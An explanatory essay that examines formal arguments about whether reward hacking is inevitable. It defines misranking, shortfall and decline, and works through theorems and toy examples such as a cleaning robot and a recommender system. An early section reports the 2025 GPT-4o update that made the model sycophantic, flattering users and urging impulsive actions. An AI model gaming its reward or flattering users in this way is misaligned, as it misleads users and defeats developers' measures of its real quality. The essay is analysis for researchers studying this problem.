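# Is reward hacking unavoidable for optimised agents?

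## What "unavoidable" could mean

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score on the measure its developers trained it on, without achieving what they meant it to measure. In a well-known case, an AI system playing a boat-racing video game steered in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target, and it takes its name from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart.

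Developers have mostly treated reward hacking as a series of faults to find and repair. In recent years, several groups of researchers have used mathematical proofs to argue that repair can never fully succeed. The proofs concern different claims, but people use the word "inevitable" for all of them.

### A chatbot and its thumbs-up button

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the offline tests generally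 came out well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

ChatGPT's training mixed many signals, so a simpler example is easier to use for defining terms. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to give accurate and helpful answers, but scores it only on how satisfied users are. The true objective is what the developer wants, written as a function that scores behaviour. The proxy reward is the measured quantity that stands in for the true objective during training, which here is the satisfaction score. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in every situation. For a language model, the policy gives a probability to each possible answer to each prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

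Optimisation is any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that the search need not reach the policy with the highest proxy reward. Real training often stops well short of it. Optimisation pressure is how hard the search pushes towards higher proxy reward. Developers can apply it during training, or afterwards by drawing several answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Drawing more answers applies more pressure.

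*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised model of training on human feedback that makes the idea exact. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose an assistant starts out agreeing with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the proxy reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. The assistant then agrees 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If correcting earns the 1 and agreeing earns the 0, agreement falls from 30% to 14% at β = 1.

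Optimisation pressure alone does not determine whether behaviour gets better or worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a prompt's false premise earn more reward, on average, than answers that correct it. Some rewards do not meet this condition. Anyone who claims that reward hacking is inevitable therefore needs to explain why the rewards developers can build will always be flawed in the relevant way, and which kind of bad outcome will follow.

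### Misranking, shortfall and decline

The weakest claim is misranking, which means that the proxy reward and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the assistant's case, a policy of giving flattering, wrong answers scores higher on satisfaction than a policy of giving blunt, correct ones. Misranking can occur even if training never brings the assistant close to the flattering policy.

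A shortfall means that the optimised agent ends up doing worse on the true objective than it could have done with the same resources. The assistant's accuracy may improve during training, but by less than it would have if some of the effort spent on charm had gone into checking facts.

Most people probably take "reward hacking" to mean decline, in which further optimisation makes the agent worse on the true objective than before. For example, the assistant might give more false answers after an update than it did the week before.

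A toy example from Skalse and colleagues shows how much these meanings differ. A robot cleans some of the rooms in a house, and the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. In their version, the proxy reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the robot may clean any combination of rooms. The last two rows of the table change the proxy and add a time limit.

| Proxy reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Rooms the robot has time for | Routine before training | True value as proxy reward rises | Best possible true value | What occurs |
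| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | none | 0, 1, 2.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | misranking |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | none | 0, 1, 2.5 | 4.5 | misranking, shortfall |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | kitchen only | 3, 4, 2.5 | 4.5 | misranking, shortfall, decline |

In the first row, the proxy gives a reward of 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen. This is a misranking, because the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 against 2.5). But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also best for the owner, so the misranking does no harm, at least if the robot adds rooms one at a time.

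The second row has a shortfall. The robot has time for only two rooms, and because the proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, it chooses the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5, over the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth 4.5. Still, each step of training leaves the owner better off than the step before.

The third row has the same reward, time limit and final routine as the second, but a different starting point. The robot already cleans the kitchen, adds the attic (true value 4), then drops the kitchen for the bedroom because cleaning the bedroom earns reward (true value 2.5). The true value rises and then falls while the proxy reward climbs from 0 to 1 to 2. Whether there is a decline depends on the baseline, so two people can disagree about whether the same optimised agent has hacked its reward because they are using different baselines.

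The implications in the other direction mostly hold. If optimisation raised the proxy reward and lowered the true value, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If training stops there, the agent also has a shortfall, since it could have kept its earlier policy. A shortfall can occur without any misranking, but only through a tie in the proxy reward. Suppose the owner values all three rooms at 1, while the proxy assigns 0 to the kitchen and 1 to each of the others. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy never reverses the owner's ranking. But a robot with time to clean the whole house gets its full reward after the other two rooms, so it may leave the kitchen dirty.

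### How the literature uses the words

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions "hackable" if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. They chose such a strict standard because nobody can predict which policies a search will pass through, but they also write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as optimising a proxy reward until the agent does worse on the true objective than some base policy, such as the model before this stage of training. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Without that condition, the definition would cover a proxy that was simply the true objective with a minus sign, which nobody would choose. Under this definition, an assistant whose answers come out mediocre but not obviously bad has not necessarily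 hacked anything. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the 2022 standard for a safe proxy far too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts their definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that a repaired reward function is not hackable in that sense. Whether hacking can be ruled out can therefore depend on how it is defined.

Other papers use such terms more loosely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It shows that as selection for proxy reward increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The true reward could therefore rise throughout, so the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable.

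*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising under information bottlenecks. It describes the 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues as covering cases where optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers true performance, but the formal definition requires only that the proxy misrank one pair of policies. The mix-up is understandable, since Skalse and colleagues informally introduce reward hacking as optimisation that "leads to poor performance", but it makes their theorem sound much more alarming than it is.

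### What "equilibrium" means in the 2026 paper

The most direct recent claim of inevitability is in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026; a different team from the survey's), which concludes that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In game theory, an equilibrium usually means that several players have each chosen their best reply to the others. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that developers and AI systems are in a contest where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

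In the model, only the agent chooses. The evaluation is fixed in advance, and the agent divides a limited amount of effort among quality dimensions, the separate respects in which an output can be good or bad, such as accuracy or brevity. The equilibrium is the division that suits the agent best under that evaluation. The agent therefore will not drift back on its own towards what the designer wanted, but the model does not cover what happens once the designer looks at the results and changes the evaluation. If the imaginary assistant's developer had added a heavily weighted accuracy check to the satisfaction score, the assistant's best response would have been different. Wang and Huang themselves recommend wider evaluation as a remedy.

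Wang and Huang still call the problem structural because they separately assume that every evaluation anyone can build leaves out some dimension of quality. Each revised evaluation then has its own best response, which again neglects some dimensions. The problem's permanence follows from this assumption rather than from the notion of equilibrium, so a sceptic should examine the assumption. Wang and Huang also discuss agents that can weaken the evaluation itself, but they present those ideas as unproved conjectures.

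### "Minimal" assumptions and the reach of a theorem

Wang and Huang call their axioms "minimal" and require that no alignment researcher should find any of them deniable. This tests how readily people will accept an assumption. In mathematics, "minimal" can instead mean that the proof fails if one removes any single premise. A proof may include a widely accepted assumption that it doesn't need, or depend mainly on a contentious one.

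The proof also relies on modelling choices that are not listed as axioms, so a reader can accept every axiom without accepting everything the proof assumes. For instance, it assumes that extra effort on any one dimension brings diminishing returns, and that the agent's behaviour can be described as maximising a particular weighted sum.

This matters because an impossibility theorem shows only that the bad outcome follows if all the premises hold. If one premise fails, the outcome may still occur, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem therefore applies to no more systems than its least widely satisfied premise does. If 99 in 100 AI systems satisfy each axiom but only 60 in 100 satisfy the assumption about the weighted sum, the theorem covers at most 60 in 100.

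Alongside their main result, Skalse and colleagues stated a more hopeful one about finite sets of policies, but its premise was too weak. They claimed that if at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take each action in each state, then for every reward function there is another that ranks the policies differently without reversing the order of any pair, and that is not indifferent among all of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem with the stricter premise that the policies' action frequencies, plotted as points, must not all lie on one line.

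A set of two policies, A and B, shows that some such correction is necessary. If the first reward function ranks A above B, a second one can rank A above B (the same ranking), rank B above A (a misranking), or rank them equally (indifference among all policies). These are the only possibilities, so the companion function described in the uncorrected claim does not exist. The corrected premise excludes this case because two points always lie on one line.

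### Three families of argument

The formal arguments for inevitability fall into three families, which differ in what they assume and in which of the claims above they support.

- **Rankings of policies.** Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, over the set of all policies including randomised ones, a proxy reward that never misranks a pair must give exactly the same ranking as the true objective, unless one of the two is indifferent among all policies.
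- **Omitted attributes.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world of limited resources in which the proxy leaves out at least one thing people care about, and give conditions under which continued optimisation drives the true objective as low as one likes.
- **Divided effort.** Wang and Huang argued in 2026, following work from 1991 by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on workers with several tasks, that an agent with a limited budget puts too little effort into the quality dimensions its evaluation does not measure.

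The 2022 and 2026 theorems are easy to confuse because both papers have "reward hacking" in the title and the later one cites the earlier. (The conference proceedings list the 2022 paper under a different title, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) The 2022 theorem establishes misranking and involves no effort budget. The 2026 theorem concerns a shortfall from the first-best, which is the division of effort that would best serve the true objective within the same budget. Neither proves a decline from the state of the world before the agent began to act. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove such a decline, but under stronger conditions.

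## Why almost any imperfect reward misranks some behaviour

Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every imperfect proxy reward misranks some pair of policies. Their proof requires a finite environment and an agent that can randomise, and it uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum. It assumes less than the other two arguments because it involves no budget of effort and no claim about which qualities a measure leaves out.

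### Visit counts

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting over time. At each step, the environment is in one of several states and the agent picks one of several actions. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. With a factor of 0.5, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step from now and a quarter as much if it comes two steps from now. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average.

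The visit count of a state and action is the number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state, with later occasions discounted in the same way. Multiplying each visit count by the matching reward and adding up the products gives the policy's value:

J(π) = sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here J(π) is the value of policy π, R is the reward function and F gives the policy's visit counts. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, and the reward function only sets the weight on each count. Geometrically, a policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and its value is a linear function of those coordinates.

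Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a very small environment in which an agent chooses at each step whether to be on the left or the right next. It starts in either place with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. Suppose the true objective gives 5 for moving from left to right, 1 for staying on the right and 0 for anything else. The proxy reward gives 3 for moving from left to right, 2 for moving back and 1 for staying on the right. The table shows the visit counts and values of the four policies that do not randomise (own calculation, with the proxy reward taken from the 2022 paper).

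| Policy | Stay left | Move left to right | Move right to left | Stay right | True value | Proxy value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always go left | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For "always go right", the true value is 0.5 × 5 + 1.5 × 1 = 4. The counts in each row add up to 2, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

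### Hackable, equivalent and trivial rewards

The definitions all refer to a chosen set of policies. Two reward functions are hackable on that set if it contains policies π and π′ such that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). A tie under either reward function does not count. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, including ties. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value.

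The two rewards in the table are unhackable on the four policies shown. Neither is trivial, and they are not equivalent, because the proxy ties "always go left" with "stay put" and the true objective does not. A designer would hope for a proxy like this, since it misses a difference between two policies but doesn't reverse the order of any. Skalse and colleagues ask when such proxies exist.

Rewards that rank policies the same way can look quite different from step to step. In potential shaping, the designer assigns a number to each state, then adds to each step's reward the discounted number of the state the agent enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the agent does not control, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the 2022 result as requiring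 the proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling. That is about right for the values of policies, but a little too narrow for the step-by-step rewards.

### A proof that uses one coin toss

The result is easiest to prove for non-stationary policies, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. (In a stationary policy, actions depend only on the current state.) An agent with memory can in effect toss a biased coin at the start and then follow one of two policies for the rest of the run.

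If the proxy reward and the true objective never misrank a pair of policies, and neither is trivial, then some policy is best on both. One such policy is any that has the highest proxy value among those with the highest true value. A policy with a higher proxy value would have a lower true value, so the two would form a misranked pair. The same reasoning gives a policy that is worst on both.

Suppose the agent follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the true and proxy values both increase linearly from their minimum to their maximum. By the intermediate value theorem, for any policy π, the mixture at some λ = α has the same true value as π, and the mixture at some λ = β has the same proxy value. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one measure and lower on the other, which is a misranking.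 So if the proxy misranks nothing, α = β for every policy. Both reward functions then rank policies by this number, so they are equivalent.

Suppose both measures are rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 10, and a policy has a true value of 6 and a proxy value of 3, so that α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. The mixture at λ = 0.45 scores 4.5 on both measures, so it ranks above the policy on the proxy but below it on the true objective. If the policy's proxy value were 5.9 instead, the mixture at λ = 0.595 would also be misranked against it. Any disagreement between the rescaled scores, however small, produces a misranked pair, so even a nearly correct proxy fails the test.

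### Policies without memory

A stationary agent, which looks only at its current state, cannot toss a coin once and stick with the result. In a hallway example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent with memory can pick a direction at random and keep going. A stationary agent that mixes "go left" with "go right" chooses again at each step and wanders back and forth, so its visit counts differ from those of the agent with memory.

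Their Theorem 1 closes this gap. It covers any set of stationary policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Roughly, the set must have volume. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. (The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards as an exception and leaves out equivalent ones.)

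The proof describes policies by their visit counts instead of their action probabilities. If a policy takes every action with some positive probability, small changes to those probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. The visit counts that policies can produce therefore include a small solid ball. Value is linear in visit counts, so inside the ball the value under each reward function rises steadily in one fixed direction. If these directions differ for two reward functions, some short step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. For example, if the true value rises towards the north on a flat map and the proxy value rises towards the north-east, a short step west-north-west increases the true value and reduces the proxy value.

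Such a step exists unless the two directions coincide. A linear function rises in the same direction everywhere, so two rewards that agree inside the small ball must agree across the whole set. Curved functions could agree in one region and disagree in another.

Corollary 2 of the 2022 paper shows that Theorem 1 still applies if we count only policies whose proxy value is within some margin ε of the best, for any ε above zero. This answers the objection that competent training never produces most possible policies, so misrankings among bad ones shouldn't matter. Value changes gradually as action probabilities change, so close to an optimal policy there is a small ball of slightly altered policies that also fall within the margin, and the restricted set still has volume. Theorem 1 also applies to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one particular action at least 99% of the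 time in each state.

### The cleaning robot, with and without randomising

The house-cleaning robot shows how much depends on randomising. Take the version in which the owner values every room at 1, the proxy pays nothing for the kitchen and 1 for each of the others, and there is time for all three. If the robot follows a fixed routine, these are the possible values:

| Proxy value | True value, kitchen left dirty | True value, kitchen cleaned |
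| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the proxy value adds at least one room that the owner values at 1, and abandoning the kitchen lowers the true value by at most 1. The true value therefore cannot fall, so the proxy is safe in the strict sense.

Even this proxy would become unsafe if the owner valued the kitchen at 1.1, because cleaning only the kitchen would then be worth more than cleaning only the attic, while the proxy would rank them the other way. Skalse and colleagues say informally that a proxy can safely leave things out as long as everything omitted is, taken together, less important than any single thing included. A proxy that gives reward only for the attic breaks this rule, because the bedroom and kitchen are together worth 2 and the attic is worth 1. Giving equal rewards for rooms of unequal worth is also safe only up to a threshold. If the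 attic is worth 1 and the bedroom 1.5, a reward of 1 for each room is safe while the kitchen is worth between 1 and 2.5, and fails once the kitchen is worth more than the other two together.

Suppose the robot can also randomise, and it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. Its proxy value is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9 (own calculation). Cleaning only the attic, every day, has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. The proxy ranks the attic-only routine higher even though its true value is lower, so the proxy that was safe for fixed routines is now hackable. This happens because the ranges of true value in neighbouring rows of the table only touch, and randomising adds rows in between whose ranges overlap with their neighbours'.

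The robot also illustrates Corollary 2. If it cleans the attic and kitchen every day and the bedroom nine days out of ten, the proxy value is 1.9 and the true value is 2.9. If it cleans the attic and bedroom every day but never the kitchen, both values are 2. Both routines are within 0.1 of the highest possible proxy value, but the one with the lower proxy value is worth 0.9 more to the owner.

Yet a robot that fully maximises this proxy leaves at least two of the three rooms clean, which is better than either policy in the first misranked pair.

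Proxies that round off detail also misrank some behaviour. Skalse and colleagues compare a smooth, bell-shaped true reward with a step-shaped proxy. For example (own calculation), suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, and a pass-or-fail proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never reverses the order of two outcomes, but it does reverse the order of the middle outcome and a 50–50 gamble between the worst and the best. The gamble is truly worth 5, more than the middle outcome's 4, but the proxy scores it 0.5, less than the middle outcome's 1.

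### When the agent has finitely many policies

The set of policies has volume because policies can randomise, so one way to avoid the problem is to allow only deterministic policies. A finite environment has finitely many of these, so Theorem 2, the more hopeful 2022 result, applies to them if they meet its corrected premise. The theorem then guarantees a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective.

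The proof starts from the true objective and gradually changes its weights until every weight has the opposite sign. By the end, every strict preference between two policies has reversed, and each had to pass through a tie to do so. At the first tie, the reward function ties at least two policies that the true objective ranked differently, but it has not reversed any preference. The proxy in the two-place environment is a reward function of this kind. Skalse and colleagues found that 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of those four policies come from some reward function, and that tying three of the policies always ties the fourth.

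The guarantee is of limited use because the safe proxy may differ from the true objective only in a single tie, and finding it this way requires knowing the true objective. The guarantee also fails if the agent may randomise. In the two-place environment, suppose the agent picks "always go left" nine times out of ten and "always go right" otherwise. This has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy value of 1.2, whereas "stay put" scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order (own calculation). Strictly speaking, a computer can store only finitely many policies, but they lie so close together that a safe proxy would presumably have to be almost indistinguishable from the true objective.

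The correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* excludes every set of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line, not just the two-policy counterexample. Along such a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay level. If we start with one that rises and gradually reverse its weights, all the policies tie at the same moment, and the reward function at that moment is trivial. This still happens if we add a third policy halfway between the two in the counterexample.

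Skalse and colleagues missed this in their original proof because they miscounted dimensions. They treated two different policies as imposing two conditions on a trivial reward, but the only condition is that the policies' values be equal. Geometrically, one condition makes the trivial rewards a wall between the true objective and its reverse. Three policies that are not in line impose two conditions, and the trivial rewards are then like a pole in a room, which a path can go around. A corollary in the 2022 paper, about proxies that only merge policies into ties, needs the same correction, because if there are only two policies and their values differ, merging them leaves nothing to rank (own observation). The 2026 paper calls its correction minor, which seems fair, since most policy sets of interest satisfy the condition it adds and Theorem 1 does not depend on it.

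### Imperfect world models

An agent with the correct reward can still misrank policies if it is wrong about how its environment works. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned estimate of how the environment responds to their actions. A delivery robot whose model underestimates ice may rank a short icy route above a long dry one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward.

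The 2022 proof does not carry over directly, because changing the reward changes only the weights in the sum, while changing the world model changes the visit counts, and value is not linear in the model's probabilities. The 2026 proof instead uses the fact that value in a finite environment is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the directions in which value rises fastest under the two models. If the directions differ, a small step raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. If they coincide throughout a small region, they agree for all policies, because an equation between such functions that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere. So on any set of policies with volume, two non-trivial world models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically. The same argument yields Theorem 1 of the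 2022 paper as a special case.

The parallel does not hold for finite policy sets, as the paper shows with a counterexample. An environment has two states and two actions, and a different action earns a reward of 1 in each state. The set contains three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one takes the same action in both states, so it earns the reward in only one of them. With a discount factor of 0.5, their values are 2, 0 and a number between 0.5 and 1.5, respectively, whatever the transition probabilities. Every world model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so there are no non-equivalent pairs of models to classify as safe or unsafe.

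The guarantee fails here, but the failure is harmless because no error in the model could mislead a planner choosing among these three policies. The paper's remark that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" sounds more worrying than this example warrants. The paper does not identify which conditions would restore a guarantee.

The paper offers a partial remedy, which is to ignore any misranking unless the two policies differ by more than a chosen tolerance under both models. For rewards between 0 and 1, it gives an exact formula for how far ahead an agent can plan before a larger misranking becomes possible. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step and the tolerance is 1, the limit is an effective horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon about ninefold, to 101 steps (own calculation from the formula).

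### From a misranked pair to a bad outcome

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A misranking counts however slightly the two policies differ. The definition also treats a policy with high proxy value and low true value the same as one with low proxy value and high true value, although training is much more likely to find the former. Their example is a robot that learns to wash dishes. Solving climate change would have enormous true value but earn no reward for clean dishes, and the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do it and then be trained not to.

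Skalse and colleagues make an exception for simple behaviours with low proxy value and high true value. An agent may learn these early in training, which would lead developers to trust the proxy, and then lose them as optimisation continues. They suggest that later work should weight each misranking by how likely it is to come up in training, or ignore misrankings where the true values are close. Their theorems don't include either refinement, and they cover only finite environments in which the reward depends on the current state and action.

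The discussion in the 2022 paper nevertheless goes beyond the theorems, arguing that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim is reasonable, because an unhackable learned reward would have to rank every policy correctly. The second needs the further premise that training is likely to move from the better policy in some misranked pair to the worse one. The discussion also acknowledges that, as of 2022, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

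Narrowing the set of policies to those a developer actually compares can change the answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the 2022 definition to two policies, a reference policy and the policy that results from optimising the repaired reward. The repaired reward is then hackable only if it and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders. This is close to what most developers want to know, and Theorem 1 does not apply to it because a set of two policies has no volume.

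Whether the agent does harm also depends on what would have happened without it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an agent's performance detrimental only if it falls below a baseline, the value attained when nobody deploys the agent. If the house would otherwise have stayed dirty, the baseline for the cleaning robot is 0. Both behaviours in the misranked pair, with true values of 1 and 1.9, are then improvements, and the proxy ranks the smaller one higher.

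Theorem 1 proves only misranking, because it includes no baseline, no limit on the agent's resources and no description of the path training takes.

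## What happens when the reward leaves something out

A proxy that misranks two policies does harm only if optimisation moves the agent from the better policy to the worse one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have modelled this movement for proxies that leave out something people care about.

### Attributes that compete

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers. Each number, called an attribute, is the level of one thing people value. The true objective depends on all L attributes, but the proxy reward depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute raises the true objective, and raising any rewarded attribute also raises the proxy reward. Both functions are continuous, meaning they have no jumps.

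The agent can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed limit. The cost is continuous and rises with every attribute, so giving up a little of one attribute always makes room for a little more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The agent changes the state gradually and may take any route through the states it can reach, provided that the proxy reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to its highest possible level, or grows without bound if it has none.

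Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the two rewarded attributes start at 1 and the other two start at 7, for a true value of 16. If the agent raises the rewarded pair together and lowers the other pair together, the true value rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the rewarded attributes reach 7.07 and the others reach 0 (own calculation). The proxy reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

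### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the optimised state converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in the limit. Suppose diversity ended up above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly, which would free some attention without changing the proxy reward. It could then use that attention to increase ad revenue, and so increase the proxy reward. The original state was therefore not fully optimised.

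This argument depends on the attributes competing. If diversity used no attention that ad revenue could use, the agent would gain nothing by lowering diversity and might leave it unchanged. The argument also requires that the agent give omitted attributes no weight. Wang and Huang relax this assumption in their 2026 model by letting the agent partly share the true objective.

Theorem 1 does not show how much harm follows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", since people might gladly trade an omitted attribute for more of the others.

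A smaller example distinguishes the neglect from the harm. An agent divides 100 units of effort between two attributes, but the proxy rewards only the first. The true value is the sum of either the square roots or the natural logarithms of the two amounts (own calculation).

| Units left for the omitted attribute | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
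| 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 10 | falls without limit |

The agent behaves identically in both columns, and an even split is best in both. With square roots, neglecting the omitted attribute reduces the true value from 14.1 to 10 at most. With logarithms, each hundredfold cut in the omitted attribute lowers the true value by roughly another 4.6, and no amount of the first attribute makes up for having none of the second. Square roots might suit the variety of music in a playlist, and logarithms a supply of food.

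The recommender is a version of the square-root case with four attributes. There are 100 units of attention to divide among them, and each attribute's value is the square root of the attention it receives.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Ignoring the floors for the moment, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have a true value of at least u must be compact for every u. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any one direction therefore leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or has a true value below u.

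Suppose the set is compact for every u. Then for any u, any continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's floor lies below it, fully optimising the proxy brings the true value down to u or lower. (If the proxy reward keeps falling away from its limit instead of settling there, the true value may rise above u again, but it keeps returning to u or lower.) Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

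The logarithmic example shows how the proof works. The attributes must be the logarithms of the amounts, because the theorem requires attributes that can fall without limit. Any feasible state with a true value of at least 4.6 gives the first attribute at most 99 units and leaves at least 1 for the second. If the floor of the second attribute is below 1 unit, the agent can get more reward than any of these states offers by giving the first attribute more than 99 units. A full optimiser will therefore choose a state with a true value below 4.6. The same reasoning works for any lower true value, with a lower floor.

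For any loss one names, the theorem shows that some floor is low enough to produce it. In any particular world, however, the floors are already fixed, and the true value can never drop below its level when every attribute is at its floor. The phrase "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract is therefore correct only if the floor can be as low as necessary.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case that meets the conditions of Theorem 2. As written, the example falls just outside their model, because the square of an attribute grows again once the attribute drops below 0. Pushing diversity below 0 would use up attention instead of freeing it, so the agent stops at 0 and the loss stops growing (own observation).

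They also give a condition that guarantees compactness and is easier to check. True value and cost must each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes. As an attribute grows, the extra true value per unit of extra cost must never rise and must shrink towards zero, which is a form of diminishing returns. The extra cost of raising any attribute must also stay above some fixed positive amount.

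Without diminishing returns, whether an incomplete proxy does harm can depend on which attribute it rewards. Suppose the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the true value is x + 2y. An agent rewarded only for y trades each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the true value keeps rising. An agent rewarded only for x makes the opposite trade, and the true value falls by 1 for every unit of y it gives up (own calculation). Compactness fails here, and this loss has no limit.

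### Floors, and a better condition

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in a philosophy journal) that compactness is too weak a condition in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak to guarantee a decline, because a high floor can prevent one. In Neth's example, the true value to people is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can go below 0, and together they must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy rewards only happiness, so the agent ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the true value declines.

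Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true objective that has a lowest possible value. If no state can be worse than some level u, the states with a true value of at least u include every feasible state, and that set is unbounded, so it isn't compact. But a lower bound does not prevent optimisation from reducing true value. Neth uses an S-shaped function to map the total of happiness and beauty to the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states, so optimisation leads to the same inferior state.

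Neth proposes two replacement conditions, which match the distinction between shortfall and decline.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that maximises the true objective, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, this implies a shortfall.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every affordable state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. This implies a decline.

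In the square-root example, Minimal Balance holds because the best division is 50–50. Actual Balance holds if all 100 units are already in use and both attributes receive some, because the true value is then above 10. If each attribute starts with only 10 units and the other 80 are idle, full optimisation raises the true value from 6.3 to 10. The shortfall remains, but the owner is better off than before (own calculation).

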